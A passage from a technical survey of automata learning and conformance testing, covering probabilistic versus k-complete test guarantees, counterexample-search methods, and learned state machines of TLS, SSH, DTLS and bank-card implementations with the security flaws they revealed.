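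Yarullin and Obiedkov describe a similar problem with real data. Their learner has to find out which sets of attributes are closed in a table of 101 animals, with attributes such as the number of legs. A set is closed if it already contains everything the table implies about animals with those attributes. Only about 0.5% of all possible sets are closed, largely because a random set often includes several different numbers of legs. A model that rejects nearly every set is therefore wrong at most about 0.5% of the time, so they recommend an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.005. They also use a stricter distance, which compares everything that follows from a set in the model and in the table, not just whether the set is closed.

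Protocols can cause the same difficulty. If a connection takes five steps and only one of ten messages is right at each step, a uniformly random sequence has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing it. A model could be wrong about everything that happens after connecting and still have an error rate well below 0.01.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

The guarantee applies to the distribution the tester used. There are infinitely many input sequences, so no uniform distribution over all of them exists, and even a tester with no preference among sequences has to decide how long the tests should be. If every test has at most 20 inputs, a pass provides no evidence about longer sequences.

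A weaker guarantee can still hold if the distribution changes. If no sequence is more than $c$ times as likely in use as in testing, the disagreement in use is at most $c\varepsilon$. But $c$ can be very large. Suppose one input has a probability of 0.1 at each step in testing and 0.2 in use. Ten of these inputs in a row are then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely in use as in testing. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is above 1 and therefore useless.

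An adversary can look for a counterexample and send it every time, which raises the error rate to 100%, however small $\varepsilon$ was. This matters for *Bridging the Gap* (2024), which combines L# with random sampling to analyse Sancus, a security architecture for small embedded processors. Its tester draws each action uniformly from those that the specification allows after the previous ones, so it wastes no tests on forbidden actions. The paper states in its theorem that the guarantee assumes sampling from the chosen distribution. Attackers instead choose actions for their effect, and an attack that needs one unlikely sequence may have a probability far below $\varepsilon$ under that distribution.

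Vaandrager objects that Angluin's result, though elegant, is unrealistic for *reactive systems*, which respond continually to their surroundings. The environment controls the inputs and may change, so there is typically no fixed distribution to sample from. For instance, a server receives different input sequences after an update to its clients, even if the server itself has not changed. He suggests starting from system logs, which often provide a distribution.

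Logs make the choice of $D$ less arbitrary, and if they also record outputs, the tester can check a hypothesis against them without running the system. But logs contain a limited number of sessions, and the tester can't reuse one that has already shaped the hypothesis. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, ten complete checks use up to 8,423 sequences. Sessions that influence one another are also not independent tests. Because logs cover only past use, a sequence that no user has sent gets no weight unless the tester adds some, even though an attacker might try it.

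### Assumptions about inputs and about the system

The guarantee of a k-complete test suite depends on the system's size but holds for any inputs the system later receives. The guarantee from random sampling holds however many states the system has, but only for inputs drawn from a particular distribution.

| | Random sampling | k-complete suite |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | inputs in use follow $D$ | at most $k$ extra states |
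| Conclusion from a pass | disagreement at most $\varepsilon$, with failure probability $\delta$ | hypothesis and system are equivalent |
| Number of tests | grows with $1/\varepsilon$ | grows with $\lvert I\rvert^{k+1}$ |
| Lock with a long combination | possible, but has almost no weight | ruled out by assumption if $k$ is small |

Neither method makes the lock easy to find. The hypothesis that rejects everything has one state, and the 20-digit lock has 22. The W-method is therefore guaranteed to find the lock only if $k$ is at least 21, which requires more than four million tests.

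Engineers can partly check the assumption about inputs, whereas no black-box test can check the number of states. They can record the inputs the system receives after deployment, compare them with the test distribution and repeat the sampling if the two have diverged. For a system open to attack, though, an assumption about future inputs is hard to defend, while a limit on the number of states may at least follow from knowledge of the design.

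When a k-complete suite is too large to finish, testers run a random selection from it. If the hypothesis passes, it probably agrees with the system on most of the suite. This does not combine the two guarantees, because equivalence requires agreement on the whole suite, and the suite's tests may look nothing like ordinary use.

### Measuring how wrong a hypothesis is

Vaandrager also found the exponential growth of complete test suites unsatisfactory, so in 2017 he called for a middle ground. Some work in this direction replaces the probability of disagreement with another measure of distance.

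*Bigger is Not Always Better* (Smetsers, Volpato and colleagues, 2014) measures how close a hypothesis is to the system by the length of the shortest counterexample, with a longer one meaning a closer hypothesis. For the one-state hypothesis of the counter, the shortest counterexample is *bba*, which has length 3. This measure requires no distribution over inputs, and a failure after three inputs counts as serious even if users rarely send them. Like random sampling, it gives little weight to missing a 20-digit lock, because the first failure comes so late.

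By this measure, L* can replace a hypothesis with a worse one. The new hypothesis has more states and fits more observations, but it may fail on a shorter sequence than the old one did. Smetsers and colleagues modified L* so that the shortest counterexample never gets shorter from one hypothesis to the next, and preliminary experiments suggested that this reduces the number of equivalence queries. Successive hypotheses are easy to compare because the learner knows both completely and can compute a sequence on which they differ. Running this sequence on the system shows that at least one of them is wrong.

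van den Bos, Smetsers and Vaandrager (2016), in *Enhancing Automata Learning by Log-Based Metrics*, generalise this to any weighting of input sequences. They add a component called the Comparator to existing learning algorithms, which ensures that the quality of the hypotheses never falls under the chosen weighting. In preliminary experiments it significantly reduced the number of inputs needed to learn correct models.

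One of their measures counts the fewest inputs needed to reach a counterexample from any state that the logged sequences lead to. An input therefore matters if it comes soon after ordinary use, even if no user has ever sent it at that point. Suppose a log contains the first 17 digits of the 20-digit combination. The lock is then three inputs away from opening, and a tester who tries all eight continuations will open it. Sampling from the logs alone would never produce the missing digits. If no log comes close to the combination, however, the hypothesis that rejects everything still scores as nearly perfect on this measure.

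In 2024, Kruger and colleagues instead kept the exact guarantee but assumed more about the system. In some industrial controllers, for example, about 100 inputs always lead to the same error state. If the tester can leave such inputs out of most of the middle part of each test, the factor $|I|^k$ shrinks to $|I'|^k$, where $I'$ is the set of remaining inputs. The resulting suites are complete for systems with the assumed structure, but black-box testing can't confirm that a system has it.

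## Finding counterexamples in practice

Complete test suites for industrial systems are often too large to finish, so most testers try to find a counterexample quickly, if one exists. The order of the tests then matters a great deal. Kruger and colleagues note that establishing equivalence requires running the whole suite, but one failed test refutes a wrong hypothesis. A suite of a billion tests is still usable if the failing test is among the first thousand.

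### The printer controller

Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, learned a model of the Engine Status Manager, a software component in printers and copiers made by the Dutch manufacturer Océ. As far as they knew, nobody had applied active automata learning to industrial control software before. The finished model has 77 inputs and 3,410 states. (The public benchmark version, *Engine State Manager of Oce Printer*, lists 78 inputs and therefore 265,980 transitions.)

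LearnLib constructed hypotheses for this component well, but it couldn't find counterexamples for some of the wrong ones. None of the existing conformance testing methods the researchers tried worked either, so they implemented Lee and Yannakakis's algorithm for adaptive distinguishing sequences. If a machine has no such sequence, the algorithm still produces a sequence that almost identifies the state, and words that separate individual pairs of states settle the remaining cases. With this combination, verifying a state took three test queries on average. The W-method may need up to 3,409 for a machine of this size.

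The learner went through 114 hypotheses, adding about 30 states per hypothesis on average. It used about 30 million membership queries, and the tester used another 30 million test queries. According to Kruger and colleagues, the tester first tried all middle parts of two inputs, then lengthened them with random inputs. For the final model, the first stage alone would take about 60 million tests, twice as many as were used for all the hypotheses together. The method was practical because the tester could stop at the first counterexample, usually with most of the suite still unrun.

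Even this tester got stuck near the end, missing behaviour that occurred only when one particular input arrived eight times in a row. Smeenk and colleagues found it by reading the code. A tester choosing uniformly at random among 77 inputs would produce a given sequence of eight about once in 1.2 quadrillion attempts. At 1,000 tests a second, that would take about 39,000 years on average.

The researchers then designed a restricted alphabet, a small group of related inputs from which the tester builds the middle parts of its tests. With this alphabet, the tester found the counterexample automatically. If the group has four inputs, for example, the same repetition comes up more often, once in 65,536 sequences of eight. But the researchers designed the alphabet after learning from the code what was missing. Someone without the code would have had no particular reason to try that group, or to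 continue testing at all.

Black-box tests also could not show that this was the last missing behaviour. To confirm the final model, the researchers built a second one directly from the software and showed that the two were equivalent. Comparing two known machines is an ordinary computation, so this check doesn't depend on the choice of tests, but it requires the source code, which most users of automata learning don't have.

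### Random tests built from the hypothesis

Randomised versions of the W-method and the Wp-method keep the three parts of a test but draw each part at random. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues, 2016) uses a typical version. Its tester picks one of the hypothesis's access sequences uniformly at random. It then adds random inputs, with a minimum of three, an average of eleven and no maximum. Finally, it adds one of the words that identify the state the system should now be in.

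For example, a randomised tester can expose the faulty four-state counter from the section on complete suites by generating the test *bbbaba*. It picks the access sequence *bb* with probability 1/3. If the middle part has two inputs, it picks *ba* with probability 1/4, and then the final word *ba* with probability 1/2. If a quarter of its tests have a middle part of this length, it generates *bbbaba* about once in 96 tests. Some longer tests also reveal the fault.

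Such a tester can reach deep states much more often than one that chooses every input uniformly. In the previous section's example, a uniformly random sequence had a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing a five-step connection. Once the connected state is in the hypothesis, a randomised W-method starts from it as often as from any other state, which is one test in 20 if the hypothesis has 20 states. The access sequences lead only to states already in the hypothesis, so finding new states still depends on the random middle part of each test.

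The length of the middle part is a matter of judgement. In Kruger and colleagues' 2024 experiments, seven out of eight tests had a middle part of three inputs, and the rest had longer ones. With ten possible inputs, there are 1,000 sequences of length three but 100 billion of length eleven. Tests with short middle parts can therefore thoroughly cover the area around known states. Longer ones reach further but sample the possible sequences so sparsely that they rarely repeat one.

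Random order also makes consecutive tests less alike. A program usually stores a test suite as a tree and goes through it branch by branch, so thousands of consecutive tests may start in the same way. Kruger and colleagues report that randomised methods beat a variety of fixed orders on average because their tests are more diverse. But the tester loses the guarantee of k-completeness unless it tracks which tests it has run and continues until it has run them all.

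### Choosing tests with mutants

Generating a test from the hypothesis takes almost no time, but running it on a real system can take seconds. A tester can therefore generate many more tests than it runs and pick the most useful ones. Mutation-based testing measures usefulness with *mutants*, copies of the hypothesis that each contain one deliberate change. A test covers a mutant if the mutant and the hypothesis give different outputs for that test.

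The most suitable changes imitate the learner's typical mistake of merging two states. The program takes two input sequences that lead to the same state of the hypothesis and redirects one of them to a copy of that state. The copy responds like the original, except that one short sequence ends in a different output. In the one-state hypothesis for the counter, for example, *a* and *b* lead to the same state. One mutant sends *b* to a copy from which *ba* ends in a different output. The test *bba* covers this mutant, and on the real counter it happens to be the counterexample.

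The tester starts with perhaps 200,000 random tests and selects a much smaller set that covers as many mutants as possible. If a selected test passes, the system cannot be any of the mutants that the test covers. This guarantee is limited because the mutants represent only a few of the ways a hypothesis can be wrong.

The developers of mutation-based testing tried it on 16 models of network software. For the 57-state model of the Ubuntu Linux TCP server, learning took about 30 times fewer inputs than with the Wp-method. For one message broker, each input took 0.6 seconds on the real system. At that rate, learning would take about 64 hours with the Wp-method and three hours with mutation-based tests. Learning with a million uniformly random tests per check produced a correct model of the Ubuntu server in only 4 of 50 runs.

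The developers also ran the Wp-method for $k = 2$ on the Ubuntu server, but limited it to the number of test inputs that the mutation-based method had needed in its worst run. The learner stopped at 27 states. Completing the suite would have shown only that the model was correct or that the system had more than 29 states. The mutation-based run found all 57 states, which proves that the system has at least 57. When the number of tests is limited, a method with no advance guarantee can therefore establish more than a complete suite that is left unfinished.

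Analysing mutants also takes time. Selecting tests for the Ubuntu server took about 324 seconds, while a simpler method that tries to cover every transition took nine. The extra time was worthwhile because the simpler method needed more than twice as many test inputs. But the number of mutants grows with the number of states and exponentially with the length of the sequence that separates the copy from the original. With 100 input sequences per state and separating sequences of two inputs, the printer controller could have about two billion mutants. Kruger and colleagues describe mutation testing as effective below about 100 states and too computationally demanding for large models.

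### Leaving out inputs that seem irrelevant

In the printer study, a person had to choose the restricted alphabet. In 2024, Kruger and colleagues automated this choice by deriving the alphabet from the current hypothesis. Their example is the coffee machine from the section on complete suites. Its four inputs are a one-euro coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. Coffee costs one euro, espresso costs two, and the machine never dispenses tea. The learner's hypothesis has two states, for a machine with and without money in it, but the real machine also remembers a second euro. The sequence coin, coin, coffee, coffee reveals the error, since the real machine dispenses two coffees and the hypothesis predicts one.

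In this hypothesis, the espresso and tea buttons never change the state. Removing them from the middle part cuts the suite for $k = 2$ from 112 tests to 12, and the counterexample is among the 12.

The hypothesis was wrong about espresso, because the button works once the machine contains two euros. The error did no harm, because the tester can reach the missing state without pressing espresso, and the learner tries every input, including espresso, once it has found that state. The restriction can therefore omit useful inputs as long as the tester can reach the missing states without them.

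Kruger and colleagues use three rules to choose the inputs:

- The first keeps every input that, somewhere in the hypothesis, leads to a different state from which the machine can still move on.
- The second makes a separate choice for each state and keeps the inputs that matter within the next few steps. In TCP, for instance, the messages that open a connection no longer matter once it is open.
- The third looks for groups of states with many transitions among them and keeps the inputs used within a group. If a vending machine accepts a 10-cent coin in some state, a 50-cent coin is probably relevant there too.

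A black-box tester can't tell which of these rules, if any, suits the system. Kruger and colleagues therefore use all three, together with the unrestricted suite, and adjust how often they draw from each based on earlier results. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the slot machines are the suites and a payout is a counterexample.

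Each of the $m$ suites has a weight $w_i$, initially 1. For every test, the program picks suite $i$ with probability

$$p_i = (1 - \gamma)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{m}.$$

If the test is a counterexample, the program multiplies $w_i$ by $e^{\gamma/(p_i m)}$. Otherwise the weights stay the same. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.2$ and, in the full version, four suites, so each suite starts with a probability of 25%. The first counterexample raises the weight of the suite that found it by 22% and that suite's probability to about 28%. No suite's probability falls below 5%, so the unrestricted suite can still produce tests that the restrictions exclude, though less often.

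Kruger and colleagues tested the mixture on 23 models of components in ASML's chip-making machines, with 25 to 289 states and 10 to 177 inputs. Each run could use at most 100 million inputs and resets. The mixture learned 12 of the models correctly in at least 80% of 50 runs. A randomised version of the printer study's method achieved this for only three. On two models the researchers examined more closely, the two methods performed about equally well while the hypotheses were small, but the mixture did better later.

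The mixture was only slightly better on 38 models of network protocols, which have at most 22 inputs. The two methods were about equal on 27 randomly generated machines, which makes sense because a random machine has no phases or groups of related inputs for the rules to find.

### Using knowledge about errors

In 2026, Kruger and colleagues introduced an error-aware learner that stops exploring at the first error. It can also use a *reference*, a DFA that accepts the input sequences expected to run without errors. They call a reference sound if every sequence it rejects causes an error, and complete if every sequence it accepts runs without one.

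A learner with a sound and complete reference needed an average of 8,368 symbols to learn the largest ASML model in this study, which has 115 states. This count includes inputs and resets in both learning and testing. Ordinary L# had found only 27 states when it reached the limit of a million symbols. A version that was given the fact that errors persist, but not which inputs cause them, found 73.

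The first of these figures comes from an idealised experiment. Kruger and colleagues extracted the reference from the known ASML model, and they say that nobody could realistically obtain one for such a system. A user could realistically obtain one for some of their other examples, such as monitors that watch a system for dangerous situations, because these come from a probabilistic model that the user already has.

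For the encryption protocol TLS, the researchers also tried references that users could produce. They wrote cautious ones by hand from the public specification, had ChatGPT-5 produce others from the same document, and learned a third kind from 10,000 random runs of each implementation. The handwritten references were sound, and a learner that relied on their soundness always beat the learner without a reference. A learner that used references without assuming they were correct usually did no better than the learner without one.

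Most of the gain therefore comes from trusting the reference. To see what happens when the trust is misplaced, Kruger and colleagues gave the learners references that broke the assumptions. These are the results over all TLS models, as percentages of runs:

| Reference | Learner assumes soundness | Learner assumes soundness and completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with four transitions redirected | 55.6% wrong, none noticed | 100% failed, all noticed |
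| Learned from random runs | 87.1% wrong, none noticed | 95.1% failed, 85.3% noticed |
| Cautious, from the specification | 0% wrong | 100% failed, all noticed |

The learner in the middle column never detected a problem because it never sends a sequence that the reference rejects. If the reference wrongly rejects a sequence, the learner records an error there without checking. The tests can't correct this because the tester cuts them off at the same point. A learner that also assumes completeness can detect when the reference wrongly accepts a sequence, because it runs accepted sequences and may see an unexpected error. With the references learned from random runs, that learner still returned a wrong model without warning in about 10% of runs.

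Learners that treated the same references as hints produced no wrong models. A similar precaution for testing is to use the bandit method to mix the shortened suite with one that doesn't depend on the reference. Kruger and colleagues prove that the mixture remains complete for systems whose errors persist, even if the reference is wrong. But completeness requires running both suites to the end, so most of the saving comes from finding counterexamples sooner.

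### Fuzzing guided by code coverage

All the methods so far use the hypothesis to choose tests, but a *fuzzer* doesn't need one. It runs a program on many altered inputs and detects crashes or other unusual behaviour. Security researchers use fuzzers to find exploitable bugs. Smetsers and colleagues used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which records what code each test executes and uses that record to select which tests to keep.

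AFL's compiler adds instructions that record every jump the program makes from one piece of code to another. AFL then alters an existing test, for example by flipping bits, changing numbers slightly, deleting a section or joining the test to part of another. If the altered test causes a jump that no earlier test caused, AFL keeps it as a starting point for further changes. AFL starts the program once and then clones the running copy for each test, which allowed about 10,000 tests a second on a single processor core.

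This feedback can reveal partial progress that the outputs don't show. Suppose a program checks a secret code digit by digit, with a separate branch for each digit. Its outputs stay the same until the whole code is right, but each correct digit makes the program run a new branch, so the fuzzer can find the digits one after another. If the program compares the whole code in a single step, the fuzzer can't detect partial matches this way. It can also overlook states that differ only in the value of a variable, because changing a variable may not cause any new jumps.

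Smetsers and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 18 programs of the 2016 RERS challenge, a competition in analysing reactive software. Participants had to prove or disprove logical properties of nine programs and determine which error statements could be reached in the other nine. The researchers ran LearnLib's TTT algorithm with their randomised Wp tests on the compiled programs, and ran AFL separately on versions compiled from the source code. They then checked whether the final hypotheses predicted the right outputs for the sequences that AFL had found.

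On the first nine programs, AFL found no further counterexamples. Smetsers and colleagues took this as independent confirmation of the learned models because AFL chooses tests so differently. This is reasonable evidence, though both methods could still have missed the same rare sequence. On the other nine, AFL found more reachable error states than the learner and tester did, but it missed some that they found, so neither method could replace the other.

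A learner could use the fuzzer's sequences as counterexamples, and Smetsers and colleagues discuss ways of combining learning and fuzzing. The main obstacle is access to the program. AFL works best with source code. It can also record code coverage while an already compiled program runs, but this makes testing two to five times slower. It cannot record coverage for a bank card or a Bluetooth chip that can only be queried from outside.

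### Comparing the test methods

In the largest comparison, Aichernig and colleagues combined six learning algorithms with seven test methods and tried them on 153 benchmark models. One of the learners was passive, so it depended on the test method for all its data. The randomised Wp-method was the best test method overall, and mutation-based testing did well on smaller models. Efficiency also depended strongly on how the learner processed counterexamples, and it varied further with the test method and the type of system. An earlier conference version, *Benchmarking Combinations of Learning and Testing Algorithms for Active Automata Learning* (2020), covered four learners and seven test methods on 39 models.

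Bharat Garhewal and Carlos Diego Damasceno published another comparison of conformance testing techniques in 2023. Kruger and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that randomised methods often find counterexamples faster than k-complete ones, and they chose their baseline's settings to match it.

The ranking changes with the systems, as the results for particular groups of models show:

| Systems | Test methods compared | Result |
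|---|---|---|
| 3 TCP servers | mutation-based, transition coverage, randomised printer method, Wp | mutation-based needed the fewest test inputs on all three |
| 4 message brokers | the same | Wp clearly worst, no clear winner among the others |
| 9 TLS servers | the same | mutation-based learned all nine, but Wp was cheapest for one |
| 23 ASML components | mixed suites, randomised printer method | mixed suites reliable on 12, printer method on 3 |
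| 38 protocol models | the same | mixed suites slightly better |

The Wp-method's results on the TLS servers depend on how many extra states the tester allows for. Most of these models needed only a small allowance, so the complete suite was short. One version of the GnuTLS library needed an allowance of three, and the mutation-based method used about a thousandth as many test inputs on it as the Wp-method. A user who doesn't know the right allowance and sets it one higher to be safe loses the Wp-method's advantage on the easy models too.

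The first three rows come from the developers of mutation-based testing, who acknowledge that they probably found better settings for their own method than for the printer method. They used one group of settings for all the systems of a kind, which makes it less likely that a good result came from lucky tuning. Kruger and colleagues also compare their mixture with a single baseline, so their results don't show how the mixture would compare with mutation-based tests on the same models.

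Many of the models in these comparisons were themselves learned from real software, such as servers. Experimenters simulate such a model and measure how many tests it takes to learn it again. This is much faster than testing the server, and it lets them recognise a correct result. But if the original study missed some of the server's behaviour, the benchmark lacks it too, so it measures only how well a test method finds states that earlier methods could already find. The printer model is an exception, because its creators checked it against the software.

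Researchers who already know the correct model can also measure how many tests are enough. In the experiments with mutation-based testing, the developers raised the number of tests per check until all 50 runs produced the correct model, then reported how much testing that took. An engineer with an unknown system can't do this. They can take the number that was enough for similar systems and add a margin, but on the printer controller even millions of tests had failed to discover one repeated input.

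## State machines inferred from protocol implementations

The model of the printer controller still lacked one behaviour after tens of millions of tests. Security researchers usually run far fewer tests on network protocols and accept smaller, less complete models. They have still found serious faults this way.

### Why protocols suit the method

A protocol session is a sequence of messages in a prescribed order, so an implementation must track how far the session has progressed. Poll, de Ruiter and Schubert's *Protocol state machines and session languages* treats this order as part of the program's input language, alongside the format of the individual messages. The most sensitive part is usually the *handshake*, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on encryption keys. It often needs only about ten types of message, so the input alphabet is small. Opening a new connection normally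 resets the session. Because every implementation of a protocol has to handle the same messages, researchers can use one mapper for all of them.

Engineers can also compare the inferred models with a written standard, though it is usually prose. The standard for TLS, which encrypts most web traffic, leaves much of the error handling to developers, so there is no single correct state machine. But engineers still know roughly what a good one looks like, with one path for each permitted handshake and any message out of order ending the connection. They can therefore spot an extra path even without a complete reference model.

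Ordinary testing tends to miss message sequences that the protocol forbids but the implementation accepts. Aarts, de Ruiter and Poll note in *Formal models of bank cards for free* (2013) that compliance tests mostly check whether required functions are present, while security also depends on the absence of unwanted ones. A correct client never sends forbidden sequences, so a server that accepts them can work normally for years. A learner tries every message in every state it has found, including messages the protocol forbids in that state.

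### Nine implementations of TLS

De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, learned models of nine TLS implementations, several of them in more than one version. They used LearnLib with a modified version of L*. Their test harness, which contained the mapper, was in effect a TLS program that could send any message at any time. It kept track of keys and random numbers so that it could encrypt and calculate correctly.

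The alphabet for testing servers had eight symbols. Five of them make up a normal session:

1. `ClientHello` opens the handshake and proposes encryption methods.
2. `ClientKeyExchange` supplies the client's part of the shared secret.
3. `ChangeCipherSpec` announces that the client will encrypt everything from now on.
4. `Finished` contains a check value calculated from all the handshake messages so far, so that the server can detect tampering.
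5. `ApplicationData` carries the actual content.

The other three inputs were an empty certificate, an empty data message and a heartbeat request, which checks that the connection is still alive. The outputs were the server's message types and special symbols for no reply, a reply the harness couldn't decrypt and a closed connection. For most servers, the harness waited between 100 and 500 milliseconds for a reply. miTLS needed 1.5 seconds because its replies sometimes came so late that they seemed to answer the next message.

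To look for counterexamples, de Ruiter and Poll used the W-method with an allowance of two extra states. They changed it so that it never extended a test beyond the point where the server closed the connection, since every later output would be the same. For one version of GnuTLS and a larger alphabet, this reduced the number of tests from 68,578 to 4,126 and the total time from over four hours to 27 minutes. These are some of their results for servers:

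| Implementation | States | Membership queries | Test sequences | Time (h:mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for Java 6.1.1 | 6 | 392 | 517 | 0:18 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 0:45 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 0:09 |
| Java (JSSE) 1.8.0_25 | 9 | 584 | 2,458 | 0:41 |
| Java (JSSE) 1.8.0_31 | 9 | 584 | 2,176 | 0:39 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1g | 16 | 1,016 | 4,171 | 0:31 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.2 | 7 | 350 | 902 | 0:06 |
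| RSA BSAFE for C 4.0.4 | 9 | 584 | 26,353 | 8:16 |

The last server took so long because it doesn't close the connection at the end of the protocol, so the shortcut saved little.

De Ruiter and Poll then examined the models by hand. They first looked for unexpected paths to a successful exchange of data, then for unnecessary states and odd error messages. Each kind of clue led them to a new security flaw, and the flaws were in three of the nine implementations.

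The model of Java's TLS library had two paths that ended in an exchange of application data. One was the normal handshake. On the other, the client left out `ChangeCipherSpec`, and the server completed the handshake anyway. The server then encrypted its own data but expected the client's data to arrive unencrypted. The programs at both ends would have treated the connection as secure, while anyone on the network could read and change what the client sent. Oracle released a fix in January 2015. The model that de Ruiter and Poll learned from the new version no longer had the flaw but still had nine states, so finding the flaw required checking where the paths led rather than counting states.

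Extra states in the model inferred from GnuTLS 3.3.8 led de Ruiter and Poll to a security flaw. A heartbeat request during the handshake led to a duplicate of the normal path, which ended in an internal error instead of a connection. This looked harmless, but they found in the source code that the request made the server erase its record of the earlier handshake messages, which it needed for the check in `Finished`. If both sides erased their records at the same moment, the handshake would succeed without protecting those messages. De Ruiter and Poll confirmed this by making their own client erase its record too. They considered the flaw hard to exploit in practice, and the GnuTLS developers fixed it in the next version.

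In OpenSSL 1.0.1j, if the client sent a second `ChangeCipherSpec` after the handshake, the server answered every later message with the same error. This error usually means that the two sides are using different keys. Closer inspection showed that the server had started to use the same keys in both directions. The OpenSSL developers fixed this fault too. The models of four successive OpenSSL versions had 16, 11, 10 and 7 states, so the code seems to have become simpler over time.

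The mbed TLS library handled empty data messages strangely, but de Ruiter and Poll saw no way to exploit this. The method could not handle OpenSSL's response to heartbeat requests, which were in an early version of the alphabet. The server saved all the requests it received during the handshake and answered them afterwards. The model would have needed a different state for each number of saved requests, so the researchers had to remove the symbol.

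In *A Messy State of the Union*, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) studied TLS state machines at the same time as de Ruiter and Poll. They wrote a reference machine by hand, rather than learning machines from implementations, and used it to generate sequences that a correct implementation should reject. Both teams found the Java flaw, but each also found flaws that the other missed. De Ruiter and Poll explain that this was partly because the two teams' tools supported different messages. For instance, only de Ruiter and Poll's tool included heartbeats, while the other team's included some older encryption options.

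### Bank cards, TCP, SSH and DTLS

The same approach had already worked on bank cards. Aarts and colleagues learned models of the payment applications on cards from Dutch, German, Swedish and British banks, using an ordinary card reader and just over 300 lines of code. The alphabet had 15 commands. Each card took between 855 and 1,695 membership queries, and the models had four to eight states. To look for counterexamples, they ran 1,000 random sequences of 10 to 50 commands, then used the W-method to check for at least one further state.

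The models clearly showed some of the designers' decisions. In the Dutch application for internet banking, the card had to verify the PIN before it would approve anything. In the application for shops and cash machines it didn't, which makes sense because the bank can check the PIN itself. But the researchers always sent the correct PIN, because a few wrong guesses would have blocked the card. They also didn't have the bank's secret keys, so they couldn't complete one of the normal transaction paths. They found no new security vulnerabilities. Radboud University's web page *Learned models of bank card protocols* warns that the models may be incorrect but adds that some have already revealed reproducible bugs.

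The Lego robot study's model of a Dutch bank's card reader showed a vulnerability that an earlier manual analysis had found. According to Radboud University's *ABN AMRO e.dentifier2*, the model of an updated reader confirmed that this flaw was gone.

Learned models of TCP are larger, including the ones with 38, 55 and 57 states from earlier sections, and are much harder to read by eye. In 2016, Fiterău-Broștean, Janssen and Vaandrager gave learned models of the Windows, Linux and FreeBSD implementations to a model checker, which explored every possible interaction between, for example, a Linux client and a Windows server. They found several cases in which the software didn't follow the standard. *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) combines the two techniques to verify the security of black-box protocols.

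Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues used the same combination in 2017 for three servers of SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer. The models had 17 to 66 states. All three satisfied the security properties the researchers checked, though the servers broke the standard in several places. To keep learning feasible, the researchers divided the protocol into three layers, each with its own alphabet of at most 21 symbols, and left out the optional messages that SSH allows at almost any time. The Terrapin attack, published in 2024, relies on such messages.

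DTLS is a version of TLS for networks where messages can get lost or arrive in the wrong order. In 2020, Fiterău-Broștean and another group of colleagues learned models of 13 implementations, using alphabets of up to 17 symbols. They found four serious vulnerabilities, including one in Java's implementation that let clients bypass authentication completely. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues note in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (2025) that the DTLS researchers changed some of the software before learning models of it, to make its responses repeatable.

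### Strict key exchange in SSH

After Terrapin, SSH developers adopted a rule called strict key exchange, which forbids optional messages during the handshake. *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) checked whether ten servers followed it. The rule also made the servers easier to learn, because almost every unexpected message should end the connection, whereas a server that accepts optional messages allows arbitrarily long handshakes. Bäumer and colleagues could therefore use 94 symbols, including messages that only a server should send and message numbers that the standard doesn't define. They learned 33 models, one for each type of key exchange each server supported.

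They also designed tests for this particular question. The tester starts with the normal handshake and inserts up to two symbols from the alphabet at any positions. If the normal handshake has $f$ messages and the alphabet has $p$ symbols, the number of tests is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{2} p^i \binom{f+i}{i}.$$

For four messages and 94 symbols, that is 133,011 sequences. The tester adds 10,000 random sequences to look a little further afield. Bäumer and colleagues compared this with general methods on an OpenSSH server, using 86 symbols:

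| Test method | Time | Queries | States found | States in the key exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed handshakes and random sequences | 3 minutes | 8,906 | 9 | 6 |
| Random sequences only | 53 minutes | 45,466 | 8 | 6 |
| Randomised Wp-method | 10 hours | 792,680 | 38 | 6 |
| Wp-method | stopped after 36 hours | 4,533,240 | 18 | 6 |

The queries include those for learning but not those answered by the cache. The fastest method produced a very incomplete model, with nine states where another method found 38. But the missing states all came after the key exchange, which was the only part in question. Studying how the server handles logins would require a different test method.

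Seven of the ten servers broke the rule, and two of these had severe vulnerabilities. In the model of Erlang SSH, which is common in network equipment, a message that should be possible only after login led to a new state during the handshake, so the server had not ignored it. The server gave no visible reply, so the model couldn't show what the server was doing with the message. Tests outside the learner then showed that the server would carry out commands from a client that had never logged in. The researchers estimated the severity at 10.0, the maximum on the usual scale, and the developers released a fix.

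### Live servers, QUIC and mobile networks

Maehren and colleagues tested TLS learning outside the laboratory, on the servers behind 7,337 internet domains whose owners invite security research. About 5,850 of these domains supported TLS on the usual port, and learning finished for 1,285 of them, or 22%. Most of the other attempts ran out of time, often because the servers' responses kept varying. One cause of this variation may be that several differently configured machines share a domain. Including 19 from partly finished attempts, the study produced 1,304 models, which had between 4 and 39 states.

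Learning a model of a live server also risks overloading the server. The researchers started with a small alphabet for each server and expanded it in steps to up to 60 symbols, caching all earlier answers. The mapper also answered some queries itself when the server could no longer give an interesting reply, such as after the connection closed. In a laboratory test, this cut the number of connections for the first alphabet from 140,707 to 2,447.

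There were too many models to read by hand, so a program marked the permitted handshakes in each one and reported every other path that didn't end in an error. On 11 domains, the server accepted two opening messages. Manual tests showed that the first message affected the connection but was missing from the final check that should detect tampering. Two other domains had a weakness in how they handled badly padded encrypted messages. Such weaknesses were already known in TLS, but no one had found one through a learned model before.

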